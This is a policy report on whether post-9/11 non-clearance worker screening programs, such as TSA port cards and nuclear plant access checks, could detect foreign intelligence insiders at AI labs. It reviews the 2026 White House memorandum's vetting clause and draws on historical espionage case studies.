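# Terrorism-era worker screening and state espionage against AI labs

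## What is vetting without a clearance, and why is it proposed for AI labs?

Non-clearance vetting is a background check that a government runs, or orders an employer to run, on private workers who will not see classified information. In the United States, such checks cover dockworkers, truck drivers, airport shop assistants, bank tellers and electricians at nuclear plants. A few programs are decades old, but Congress and federal agencies built or enlarged most of them after the September 11, 2001 attacks to guard against terrorism. The usual check compares a worker's name and fingerprints with criminal, immigration and terrorism records, and the worker then receives a card or badge or is refused one.

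In June 2026 the White House raised the possibility of government help with vetting at AI companies. The danger is a recruited insider, an employee who has been paid, persuaded or coerced to work secretly for a foreign intelligence service. A service might also plant its own agent as an employee. It is unclear whether existing screening programs suit this problem, though they are a natural model because they already screen millions of people outside the clearance system.

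### Clearances and credentials

A security clearance is a government decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information. People cannot apply on their own; a federal agency, or a company with classified work, has to sponsor them and show that the job requires this access. The applicant fills out a long questionnaire about past addresses, debts, relatives, travel and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers, and for the higher levels they also interview people who know the applicant. A government adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance based on the whole record, including foreign ties. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance. Someone who fails to get one cannot do classified work, so a large contractor may move them to other duties, while a small one may well have no other job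 for them.

Vetting without a clearance covers more people than clearance vetting and relies far less on judgment. *Transportation Security* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, describes 17 credentialing programs that then covered about 15 million transport workers. The programs were run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the 2001 attacks. Each centers on a security threat assessment, in which TSA searches government databases for known ties to terrorism and checks whether the worker meets set requirements on matters such as immigration status and criminal history. The criminal history check relies largely on a fixed list of disqualifying offenses.

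The searches are also shallower than a worker might expect. GAO found that TSA generally had the access to FBI criminal records that the law allows for purposes outside criminal justice, which TSA compared to what a private company gets when it checks a job applicant. The FBI said it had no legal authority to give more. A clearance investigator gathers information about a person, whereas a threat assessment mostly relies on records that other agencies already hold. This is probably due in large part to the number of people screened, since no agency could interview 15 million people.

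Who decides depends on the program. For port workers, TSA makes the decision and issues the card, and the port only verifies it. For truckers who carry hazardous materials, a state licensing agency issues the endorsement if TSA reports a favorable result. At airports, TSA checks for terrorist ties and immigration status, and the airport judges the criminal record and issues or revokes the badge. Local authorities may add their own requirements. They had done so at 11 of 17 ports that GAO examined, and local agencies at three of those ports ran further criminal checks.

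A worker who is refused loses a particular kind of access, and how much that matters depends on the job. A trucker without the endorsement can still drive other loads, but a dockworker without a port card cannot enter secure areas unescorted, and so effectively cannot do many dock jobs.

### What each program was meant to prevent

The main programs, with the harm behind each, are these:

- Port workers need a Transportation Worker Identification Credential, a biometric card that Congress required in 2002 to keep attackers away from ships, cargo and terminals.
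- Truckers who haul hazardous materials need a TSA assessment before a state will endorse their licenses, so that a terrorist cannot get hold of a tanker of fuel or toxic gas by taking a driving job.
- Airport badge holders, from mechanics to shop staff, go through checks meant to keep a would-be hijacker or bomber from reaching aircraft and passengers by the staff entrance.
- High-risk chemical plants had to screen people with access to sensitive areas, including for terrorist ties, to prevent the theft or deliberate release of dangerous chemicals, until the program's legal authority lapsed in July 2023.
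- Banks with federal deposit insurance may not, without official consent or an exemption, employ people with convictions for dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering, a rule from 1950 that protects deposits from fraud and embezzlement.
- Nuclear plant operators must establish that anyone with unescorted access is trustworthy and reliable, chiefly to prevent sabotage that would release radiation.

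The bank rule differs from the other five in its age and in its concern with theft. The others guard against physical attack. They use credentials to control who gets near the aircraft, the tank or the reactor, because an attacker needs to be close to it. None of the six is mainly meant to stop a worker with a good record from quietly copying information for a foreign government, though a check built for one purpose can still catch something else.

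### Why lab staff fall outside the clearance system

Security clearances govern access to classified information, which under federal rules must be information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. An AI model that a company trains with its own money and for its own business ordinarily falls outside that definition. The law treats it as a trade secret, even though it may matter more to national security than many secret documents. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), describes the government as a large customer for a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". As a customer, the government has no general power to decide who works in a supplier's research department.

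Some people at the labs hold clearances because they work on government projects. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under which cleared AI specialists help evaluate and harden commercial models for national security uses. But a clearance only covers access to government secrets, and the company still decides which researchers may open its own most valuable files, usually based on an ordinary employment check and any internal rules it has adopted.

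Those files are valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without paying to train it. The source code includes the software that prepares data, trains models and serves them to customers. A rival who obtained it would still have to train a model, but would avoid many mistakes. Research plans and experimental results are also valuable, including results showing that an expensive line of work failed. They may be the hardest to protect, because an employee can memorize the important parts.

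AI labs also have models that the public cannot use. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), Anthropic gave only trusted organizations access to Mythos, a model that can rapidly find weaknesses across computer networks. It did so under a controlled program, which it was then extending to about 150 more organizations. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Even when a lab withholds a model from customers, some of its staff must still work with it.

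Not every employee can reach all this. An engineer who keeps a model running may need the weights but not next year's research, and someone in accounts may need neither. The comparison with a port is therefore loose. A port card gets its holder through the gate, while a lab protects its valuables with computer permissions that can differ from person to person. A thief can also copy a lab's files and leave the originals in place, so the company may not notice the theft.

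### What the June 2026 memorandum provides

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. Most of it concerns the adoption of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies, but Section 4(c) directs four officials to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" within 120 days to help secure the country's most advanced AI technologies. The officials are the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and the Director of the NSA, who is to act through that agency's AI Security Center. They must consult the President's science and technology adviser.

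Six possible forms of partnership are sharing threat intelligence, running joint exercises in which teams attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, "assisting with personnel vetting", doing joint security research that companies could not do alone, improving physical and cyber security for data centers, and providing technical support like the support defense contractors receive.

Section 4(c) says the agencies "shall" seek partnerships, but only with "willing" companies, so any company can decline. The six forms of partnership follow the words "may include", so the agencies could meet the deadline in full with partnerships that involve no vetting. The law firm Crowell & Moring also reads the effort as voluntary in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Section 4(c) does not specify which employees a check would cover, what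 records it would draw on, or who would act on the result. "Assisting" could mean anything from running names through intelligence databases to advising a company on its own hiring. The section creates no credential and does not require lab workers to get the government's permission to work.

Section 4(c) also does not point to the terrorism-era programs as the model. TSA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, whose Secretary received the memorandum but is not one of the four officials responsible for the partnerships. Those four work with clearances and intelligence, so their help might look more like a counterintelligence review than the screening for a port card, but this is a guess.

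The only threat Section 4(c) specifies is distillation, in which an outsider queries a model repeatedly and trains another model to imitate its answers. Government Executive notes that in April 2026 the White House accused China of doing this on an "industrial scale". Staff vetting does little to prevent distillation, because the attacker can work from outside as a customer. The case for vetting therefore has to rest on the risk of espionage through people who already have access. The government could add knowledge that labs lack. A lab can confirm a degree and call a former employer, but an intelligence agency can sometimes find out that an applicant's friendly business contact is a foreign intelligence officer, which a lab ordinarily cannot.

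A company in conflict with the Pentagon might hesitate to hand over personal details of its staff. Nguyen and Horowitz recount that the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its models, and that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Voluntary schemes can also come to be expected. Crowell & Moring raise that possibility about another part of the memorandum, a planned reserve of private AI experts, and ask whether joining might become, in practice, a condition of doing business with the Pentagon. The same could happen with vetting, though nothing in the text requires it.

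### After the deadline, and the September accord

The 120 days ended on about October 3, 2026. Section 4(c) does not require the agencies to announce a partnership or publish its terms, and the agencies and the labs would both have reason to keep quiet, because publishing how a lab screens its staff would help people evade the screening. The absence of an announcement would therefore be weak evidence that no lab has accepted help with vetting. The arrangement that Small Wars Journal described in June shows that some cooperation was already under way, but its stated purpose was work on models, not vetting staff.

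On September 29, four days before the deadline, Trump signed an AI safety accord with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls, independent outside auditors and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Duball adds that nobody announced a means of enforcement.

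In context, "robust internal controls" seems to refer to controls on what the models do, though the phrase could also cover the screening of employees. The controls that Duball describes monitor the capabilities and alignment of models. The auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies also undertook to keep their models from breaking into other people's computers. None of the three press accounts of the accord mentions staff vetting.

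*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that an executive order came out on the same day. The Straits Times mentions an instruction to federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but no checks on lab employees. News stories leave things out, so the order may still have a provision on vetting. On the public record, the four words in Section 4(c) remain the clearest federal opening for vetting.

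The proposals leave the design open, and the easiest option is to copy an existing program. This report tests the claim that a program copied from the terrorism era would check for the wrong things. It would search for convictions, immigration problems and terrorist ties, while a foreign intelligence service would look for a person with useful access and might well prefer someone with none of these. The claim would be wrong if recruited insiders often had such records. It could also be true of the check at hiring but not of other parts of the same programs, such as proof of identity or the duty of colleagues to report what they see.

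## What do the terrorism-era programs look for?

One federal rule, part 1572 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers both the port card and the hazardous-materials endorsement, and TSA treats the assessments for the two as comparable. GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026) reports TSA's count that about 2.3 million people held the card and 1.2 million held the endorsement in December 2025. The rule is public and detailed enough to show which applicants would fail at each step.

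### The application and the fingerprints

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Credentialing and Security Threat Assessments* (2015) lists the details that an applicant for a port card supplies: legal name and any earlier names, current and previous addresses, date and place of birth, height, weight, hair and eye color, immigration status, employer, and the reason the job requires the card. Applicants also state whether they served in the military and what type of discharge they received. Providing a Social Security number is voluntary, but leaving it out delays the assessment and may prevent it. Applicants then sign a statement that they meet the rule's standards or are asking for a waiver, and they can be fined or imprisoned for knowingly lying.

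These details help TSA find the right person's records but give it little to judge the person by. The application has no questions about debts, income, relatives, foreign travel or foreign contacts. Applicants do not list references, and the rule does not provide for an interview. Applicants who hold a security clearance may mention it, which can speed up the decision.

Applicants also give their fingerprints, which go to the FBI. The FBI returns any criminal record that matches, and TSA compares the record with a fixed list of felonies.

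### The offense list

Some felonies on the list disqualify an applicant permanently. Others, which the rule calls interim offenses, disqualify anyone convicted within the past seven years or released from prison for the crime within the past five. The disqualification ends only after both periods have passed, so a smuggler who went to prison on the day of conviction and served four years would wait nine years from that day. A verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity counts as a conviction.

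Sorted by the harm they might predict, the offenses fall into four groups:

- Violence and physical attack: terrorism, murder, explosives crimes, bomb threats and crimes involving a major transport security incident are permanent bars. Weapons offenses, arson, kidnapping, rape, robbery and assault with intent to kill are interim.
- Illegal traffic: improper transport of hazardous materials is a permanent bar. Smuggling, drug distribution, immigration violations and fraudulent entry into a seaport are interim.
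- Dishonesty and corruption: fraud, identity fraud, money laundering linked to another listed crime, bribery and extortion are all interim. Welfare fraud and passing bad checks do not count.
- Disloyalty to the country: espionage, sedition and treason are all permanent bars.

Racketeering is a permanent bar if it involved a crime from the permanent list, and otherwise an interim one.

Violent crimes are the largest group on the list, as one would expect in a program against attacks on ships and tankers. The dishonesty offenses are closest to what a lab might fear from an employee who sells secrets, but they disqualify workers only for a limited time. The list omits ordinary theft and the theft of trade secrets. GAO noted in 2011 that New York State had added larceny and burglary to the federal list for its own hazardous-materials drivers. The list includes espionage but doesn't define it,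 so it is unclear whether this covers economic espionage, the separate federal crime of stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

Espionage is the first offense on the permanent list, but TSA's *Standards for Security Threat Assessments* require a conviction or an insanity verdict. They also bar anyone who is wanted or under indictment for a listed felony, until the warrant is lifted or a court dismisses the indictment. The offense list therefore excludes only spies whom the authorities have already caught, or at least identified and charged. It does not exclude a spy whom nobody suspects, or a suspect whom the FBI is still investigating, because an open investigation does not by itself produce a conviction, a warrant or an indictment.

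The espionage entry adds almost nothing to an AI lab's screening. An ordinary employment check or a quick web search would usually turn up an American espionage conviction, and few people with one would apply to a lab under their own names.

### Immigration status, watchlists and mental capacity

The immigration check tests whether the applicant has an acceptable legal status. US nationals, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum qualify. Holders of several temporary work visas also qualify, including the H-1B for specialty occupations, the L-1 for transfers within a company and the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability. People in removal proceedings may not apply for a port card. TSA confirms the applicant's status in federal databases and may check that their registration numbers are valid.

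American technology companies use these visas to hire researchers from abroad, so a foreign researcher who works lawfully at a lab would normally pass. Applicants state their country of birth, but no country of origin alone disqualifies them. The few provisions for particular countries, such as those for Canadian and Mexican truck drivers, only make more people eligible to apply. The check can exclude someone without lawful status, but it does not examine ties to a foreign government, and US citizens pass it automatically.

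TSA then runs what the rule calls an intelligence-related check. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of Maritime Terrorism Threats* lists the main databases checked for port workers. They are the FBI's fingerprint system, its National Crime Information Center, TSA's own vetting system, and the terrorist watchlist, which is the government's central list of known or suspected terrorists. The rule also mentions Interpol and other international databases.

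Watchlist matches are rare. The inspector general counted 214 confirmed matches between fiscal year 2008 and January 2017 among people who held or had applied for a port card, and TSA had issued more than 4.9 million cards by May 2018. TSA asks the FBI whether to approve or reject a person who matches, so a match does not always lead to rejection. The auditors found that some people on the No Fly list had active cards.

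Some of the FBI agents who advised TSA did not understand the decision. The auditors interviewed a sample of agents connected with 17 matches, and a third could not explain what a port card was or what access it gave. One FBI unit wrote memos describing two cardholders as potential threats to transportation, but the auditors found no evidence that the FBI ever sent the memos to TSA. Agents also worried about how a refusal would affect open investigations, presumably because it can alert a suspect. Counterintelligence officers would have the same worry about a suspected spy at a lab, so even good information might not lead to a refusal.

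The last test is mental capacity. Applicants fail if a court or other authority has found that a mental illness or similar condition makes them dangerous or unable to manage their own affairs. They also fail if an authority has formally committed them to a mental health facility. Voluntary admissions and stays for observation do not count. A grievance against an employer or a gambling habit would not matter unless it had led to such a formal ruling.

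### The decision

TSA's *Standards for security threat assessments*, as they stood in May 2025, list four grounds for refusal: a disqualifying offense, the wrong immigration status, a threat that TSA finds through its other searches, and lack of mental capacity. If none applies, TSA issues a "Determination of No Security Threat". Otherwise, it sends the applicant an initial refusal and explains the reasons. The refusal becomes final after 60 days unless the applicant appeals or asks for more time.

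Much of the screening work is checking criminal records. In November 2010 TSA estimated that it had run about 3 million assessments that included a criminal check, according to GAO. More than 40 percent turned up some kind of record, which staff then had to review. TSA sent initial refusals for potentially disqualifying offenses to about 62,000 applicants, or roughly 2 percent of everyone checked. Some of those applicants would have won on appeal or obtained a waiver.

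Suppose a software engineer agreed last year to pass files to a foreign intelligence officer for money. She has no criminal record, her immigration papers are in order, she is not on a terrorist watchlist, and no court has ruled on her mental health. She would get the card unless someone had already warned the government about her.

The government does not treat the card as general proof of trustworthiness. TSA and the Defense Department explored whether port workers could use their cards to enter military facilities. TSA officials told GAO that the effort failed because the department had different security and vetting standards.

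### A broad legal standard with narrow data

The rule can be read more broadly, because the third ground for refusal does not depend on a conviction. Section 1572.107 lets TSA find a threat by searching watchlists, international databases and any other database relevant to whether someone "poses, or is suspected of posing, a security threat". According to GAO, TSA's regulations count someone as a security threat if the agency finds or suspects that the person endangers national security or transportation security or poses a terrorist threat. Because national security is listed separately from terrorism, a suspected foreign agent easily fits the definition.

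The section also lets TSA refuse someone over a serious crime missing from the offense list, extensive convictions in any country, or more than 365 consecutive days in prison. Someone convicted of stealing trade secrets could therefore be refused. Section 1572.5 lets TSA revoke a card at once if it finds an immediate threat to national security.

TSA has the legal power to act on a credible report that a dockworker is secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. It is much less clear that TSA would receive such a report. The application does not collect information about foreign contacts, and the databases that the Justice Department's inspector general describes are meant to identify criminal, immigration and terrorism-related offenses.

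TSA has had trouble getting complete data even on terrorism. An audit of airport workers by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015), quoted by the research blog beSpacific, found that TSA had not identified 73 people with terrorism-related codes who worked for major airlines, airport vendors and other employers. TSA missed them because the policy on sharing watchlist data did not authorize it to receive all such information. A House subcommittee also reported gaps in the intelligence data available to TSA in *America's Airports* (2017).

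These findings are old, and the policy may have changed. The full contents of TSA's vetting system are not public, so outsiders can't rule out that it holds some counterintelligence data. But TSA didn't have access to every terrorism code even for a counterterrorism program, so it seems unlikely that it routinely received the names of suspected spies, which intelligence agencies tend to guard closely.

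The "other analyses" section may be the part of the rule most worth copying for AI labs, because a program that could refuse people only for listed crimes could not act on a warning from an intelligence agency. But the section's usefulness depends on the information available, and TSA's information comes from a system that other agencies set up to find terrorists.

### What TSA can see of a criminal record

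The criminal check has also relied on incomplete information. The limits on TSA's access to criminal records that GAO described in 2011 came from the National Crime Prevention and Privacy Compact Act of 1998, which governs how states and the federal government exchange those records. The law separates criminal justice work, such as arrests and prosecutions, from other uses, such as employment checks, licensing and national security clearances. The FBI put TSA's assessments in the second group. TSA objected that its purpose was to prevent attacks, not to judge whether someone was suitable for a job.

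At the time, the FBI's fingerprint check gave TSA state-level records from only 15 states, with more limited access to records from the others. The results often left out the outcome of a case, the sentence or the release date. TSA needs these facts to apply the offense list. For example, it cannot apply a five-year period after release without knowing when the person left prison. GAO cited a 2006 Justice Department report that about half the records in the FBI's national index had no final outcome. Of TSA's 62,000 initial refusals, about 23,560 involved a case with no recorded outcome. In such cases, the rule requires the applicant to prove in writing within 60 days that the arrest did not lead to a conviction.

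An airport security official told the House subcommittee behind *America's Airports* that someone could pass the airport's ten-year criminal check after spending all ten years in prison.

TSA's access to state records has since improved. By late 2012, a pilot project was bringing in records from 24 more states, according to GAO. A joint assessment by TSA and the FBI concluded that relying on the FBI's record alone carried a risk, and that the additional state records significantly improved TSA's decisions. That work led the FBI to upgrade its systems, and the upgrade, finished in September 2014, adds state records to all the FBI's responses. GAO closed its recommendations as implemented.

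A February 2026 executive order (Federal Register, 2026) directed the Attorney General to give the Department of Homeland Security access to criminal records for screening and vetting "to the maximum extent permitted by law". TSA officials told GAO that TSA and the FBI were still discussing in May how to carry it out. These changes all improve the search for people with criminal records, but even full access to the country's police records would not stop a recruited insider who has no record from passing.

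### How the other programs compare

The table compares the port check with the others and shows only what the federal programs require. Many employers ask for more.

| Program | Records searched | What disqualifies | Finances, references or foreign contacts examined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port workers and hazardous-materials drivers | FBI criminal records, immigration databases, terrorist watchlist, other government and international databases | Listed felonies, wrong immigration status, a finding that the person is a security threat, lack of mental capacity | No |
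| Airport workers | FBI criminal records, immigration databases, terrorist watchlist | Listed offenses within ten years, lack of lawful status, a threat finding by TSA | No |
| High-risk chemical plants (lapsed July 2023) | Identity, criminal history, right to work, terrorist watchlist | No federal list of crimes; each plant described its checks in a security plan | Not required |
| Insured banks | Criminal history, which the bank looks into | Convictions for dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering, unless officials consent or an exemption applies | Not required by the hiring ban |
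| Nuclear plants | Criminal, credit, employment, education and military history; references; drug, alcohol and psychological screening | Failure to meet a general standard of trustworthiness and reliability | Finances and references, yes; foreign contacts are not on the regulator's published list |

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the chemical program until it lapsed. CISA's *CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standard (RBPS) 12(iv)* required four background checks on staff and unescorted visitors with access to restricted areas or critical assets. Plants could run most of these checks themselves, but they needed the government for the terrorist check because private companies cannot search the watchlist. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) reports that Congress had not restored the program's authority by September 2026.

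When the authority lapsed, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people against the watchlist. It had been spending about $500,000 a year on this, according to GAO, or roughly a dollar per person. Matching names against a list takes much less work than investigating someone's life. The plants paid separately for their other checks.

GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary watchlist checks and ask Congress for the authority if necessary, but the Department of Homeland Security did not agree. CISA told GAO that it had no explicit authority to bring back the old program and had not formally assessed whether existing law allowed a voluntary one. An AI lab that wanted the government to check its staff could face the same problem, because even with the lab's consent, an agency would need legal authority to run the names and handle the personal data.

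Screening at nuclear plants differs from the other programs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Access Authorization* lists reviews of a worker's military, criminal, credit and education history, interviews with references, drug and alcohol tests, and a psychological screening. An archived version also lists employment history, including every period of unemployment. The rules also require trained supervisors to watch for changes in behavior.

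This inquiry is more like a small clearance investigation than a port card check. It can reveal large debts, an invented degree or a year that the worker cannot account for, none of which would appear in a criminal record. Its standard is also broader than a list of crimes. A rule for newer types of plant, dated March 2026 in eCFR's *Security Requirements at Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), covers unreasonable risks to public health and safety or to "the common defense and security". It too requires a credit history check.

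The nuclear program only partly dates from the terrorism era. The commission published the original access rule in 1991, ten years before the September 11 attacks. Orders issued after the attacks made background investigations more thorough, according to the Federal Register's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009). The program's requirements may now be eased. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, is meant to reduce the regulatory burden on plants, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* lists access authorization among the subjects the proposal covers.

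The leading AI labs have far fewer people with access to their most valuable files than TSA has cardholders, so they could at least feasibly run an inquiry on the nuclear model. They would still need to add a question about foreign ties. Nothing on the commission's published list requires anyone to ask whether an applicant has, for example, a close friend at a foreign ministry, though a reference might happen to mention it.

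## How do foreign intelligence services gain insiders, and what do those insiders' records show?

A foreign intelligence service can recruit one of its target's employees, send someone to apply for a job there, pressure an employee, or accept a volunteer. For screening, the main difference is when the person's tie to the foreign state begins. A check at hiring can find a tie only if it already exists and has left evidence in the records it covers.

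Most of the cases below come from Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), written for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The Defense Department founded PERSEREC after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years.

### Recruiting an employee

Recruiters usually start with friendship and small favors and ask for secrets later. Tai-Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a Chinese intelligence officer, met Gregg Bergersen at a party in 2006. Bergersen was a weapons analyst at the Pentagon who hoped to retire into a well-paid consulting job. Kuo said he was setting up a defense consulting firm in Taiwan and would need partners. He took Bergersen to restaurants and to Las Vegas, where Kuo paid for Bergersen's gambling. Kuo first asked for public reports, then for restricted and classified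 ones. A hidden FBI camera filmed Kuo putting a bundle of cash into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen thought the information was going to Taiwan, but Kuo sent it to China.

Bergersen already had a Top Secret clearance when he met Kuo, so no check at hiring could have found the tie. A later check might have picked up the gambling trips to Las Vegas, but such trips are common, and cash leaves little trace in bank records.

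Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii, was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defense conference. They began an affair, and he gave her classified information. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, and he listed her on the forms but changed her name to a man's. Prosecutors never charged her, so her role remains unclear.

A service can also find potential insiders through their careers. Kyzer warns in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* (2026) that foreign adversaries exploit résumés, recruiting and professional relationships. Such an approach would look much like the messages AI researchers get from ordinary recruiters.

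### Placing someone before hiring

When a service sends its own candidate, the tie exists before the application. In principle, an investigator could find it.

Cuba's intelligence service repeatedly gained insiders by recruiting students. In 1983 it recruited Marta Velazquez, a graduate student in Washington, who then recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. Both went to Cuba for training in 1985. Americans could not legally travel there, so they flew to Madrid, picked up false passports, continued to Prague, and changed passports again. A check of their own passports would probably have shown only a trip to Spain. Velazquez went on to work for several federal agencies. Montes, who reported to Cuba for 17 years, became the top Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

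A Cuban official also recruited Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, and told Myers to look for a job in Washington with access to secrets. Myers, who had been teaching on contract at the State Department, took a post there in 1985 that came with a clearance. The couple spied for about 30 years out of sympathy with the Cuban revolution and took no payment, so there was no unexplained income to find.

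John Yai, a Los Angeles businessman working for North Korea, tried to get young Koreans into jobs with access to classified information. He left a financial trace, since his handlers paid him at least $18,000 and he later pleaded guilty to customs violations for failing to declare money he brought home.

Placement and recruitment can overlap when people change jobs. Kuo met James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, at a country club in the late 1990s. He paid Fondren $800 to $1,500 per paper on Asian affairs and took him to China to meet the man who wanted the papers. In 2001 Fondren returned to the government and got his Top Secret clearance back. By then an investigator could have found that his consulting business had a single client and that he had traveled to China with that client, but Fondren would not have had to disclose either fact on a port card application.

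### Pressure through family or legal exposure

A foreign intelligence service can pressure an employee by threatening relatives who live in its country, or by using a court case, business or other interest the employee has there. The vulnerability usually exists before hiring, but the threat may come years later, once the employee has access to something useful. Immigration files show where a person was born and may identify relatives, and travel records show visits. But these records look the same whether or not anyone has threatened the employee.

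Known cases of coercion are uncommon. Fischer, in *Treason 101*, analyzed 148 Americans convicted of espionage between 1945 and 1998. Coercion was a factor for six of the 30 recruited by a foreign service, and for none of the volunteers. Herbig found that coercion was a motive for only two people who began spying after 1989. She attributes the decline to the fall of the Iron Curtain, which had trapped relatives of many Americans, and to growing acceptance of homosexuality, which made threats of exposure less effective.

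Both studies cover Americans, but AI labs also employ foreign citizens, who are more likely to have parents or siblings within reach of a foreign police force. Seth Jones told Congress in written testimony in July 2026 (*25 Years After 9/11*) that Chinese intelligence intimidates members of the Chinese diaspora in the United States. The studies' figures on coercion may therefore understate the risk at AI labs.

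### Accepting a volunteer

Most of the Americans in Herbig's study volunteered to spy. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, resented the terms of his retirement in 1989 and took classified Navy documents with him. He later tried to sell them for $100,000 in an FBI sting. Brian Orr, a computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, retired in 2011 after losing his access and took technical data on a satellite control network. He sold it to the FBI for $5,000, thinking the buyer represented China.

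A volunteer may have no tie to a foreign state until he offers to help one, and Charlton and Orr made their offers after they had left their jobs. No government database would have contained Charlton's anger about his retirement terms. The first trace of a volunteer is often his contact with the foreign state. Among people who began spying after 1989 and whose method Herbig could establish, about a quarter started by contacting a foreign embassy.

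### What PERSEREC found

Herbig studied 209 American citizens who began spying, or trying to, between 1947 and 2015. Most had been convicted of espionage or a related crime. She also included people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial, if the evidence against them was clear, and people who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. She relied mainly on press reports, court papers and books. The table gives her counts by the period in which each person began.

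| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 | 15 | 16 |
| Recruited by family or friends | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Held a security clearance at the start | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Known to have foreign relatives | 36 | 18 | 31 |
| Known to have received no payment | 19 | 41 | 34 |

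Herbig's tables on the spies' backgrounds don't show how many had earlier criminal convictions. The Department of Defense's public notice about the underlying database lists foreign relatives, payments and substance abuse among the details collected, but not criminal history.

Of the 209 people, 138, or about two-thirds, held a security clearance when they began, so the government had already reviewed their criminal records and accepted them. A clearance is indirect evidence and does not require a spotless past, but most of these people could presumably have passed the criminal check for a port card as well.

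A record can also look clean because the applicant hid or falsified parts of it. The Washington Times (2008) reported on an earlier PERSEREC study in which nine of the 11 most recent spies had clearances. Three of those nine had hidden parts of their past, invented identities or used false documents when they applied.

Foreign ties are much more common in the data. Among the 67 people who began spying after 1989, 31 had foreign relatives and 39 had foreign business contacts, professional contacts or acquaintances. Even among the 44 born in the United States, 19 had such contacts, though some may have met them through spying.

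Fischer found that 70 percent of the people recruited by foreign services had foreign relatives, compared with 33 percent of the volunteers and 39 percent of the whole sample. Fischer describes the overall figure as substantially higher than among cleared staff in general, but gives no number for them. In most cases the relative had no role in the recruitment, and most of the relatives came from friendly countries. A foreign tie therefore seems to be a better warning sign than a conviction, but still a rather weak one.

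Later PERSEREC research supports this. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner et al., 2019) studied 83 people convicted of crimes involving the unauthorized removal of Defense Department material. It compared each person's behavior before arrest with the 13 guidelines officials use to decide on clearances. The ten most common warning signs fell under foreign influence, foreign preference, personal conduct and the handling of protected information. Criminal conduct fell between the most common and least common groups. Some of these matches are unsurprising, since someone who steals secret documents has by definition mishandled them.

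Financial problems, drugs and alcohol were among the least common signs, even though money was the most common motive. These findings are compatible, because people can want money without being in debt, and press reports may not mention debts. Herbig also found that money was the main motive for 25 of the 67 most recent spies, while loyalty to another country or cause was the main motive for 24. A credit check would probably have flagged some of them, but these figures give little reason to expect it to flag most.

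Personal problems appear more common in Fischer's older sample, where more than 42 percent were known to have abused drugs or alcohol. The two studies cover different periods and may define abuse differently, so it is hard to say which better reflects what a lab would face.

Herbig does not give the time between hiring and the first act of espionage either, but age is a rough substitute. Half of the people who began spying after 1989 were at least 40, so many had probably worked for years before then, though not necessarily for the same employer. Jaros and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that people "rarely join organizations with an intent to do harm." On this view, the placed Cuban agents are exceptions.

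### Who is missing from the data

These studies include only spies whom the authorities identified. Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly other cases, some secret and some undiscovered. In Fischer's sample, the authorities stopped almost 40 percent of volunteers before they could pass anything on, but only 7 percent of recruits. A volunteer has to find a buyer, who may turn out to be an FBI agent, while a recruit has a professional handler. So recruits probably make up a larger share of all spies than of known ones.

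The same bias affects the data on personal problems. Fischer found more substance abuse among people who were caught before passing information than among those who passed it. Careful, sober spies with orderly lives are more likely to be missing from the data.

The samples also come mostly from government. Of Herbig's 209 people, 161 were in the military, the civil service or contracting jobs. She coded only one case as economic espionage, the category closest to stealing a model from an AI lab. Her sample excludes foreign citizens, such as Yu Xin Kang, the Chinese intelligence officer who worked in Kuo's furniture store and carried his documents to Beijing.

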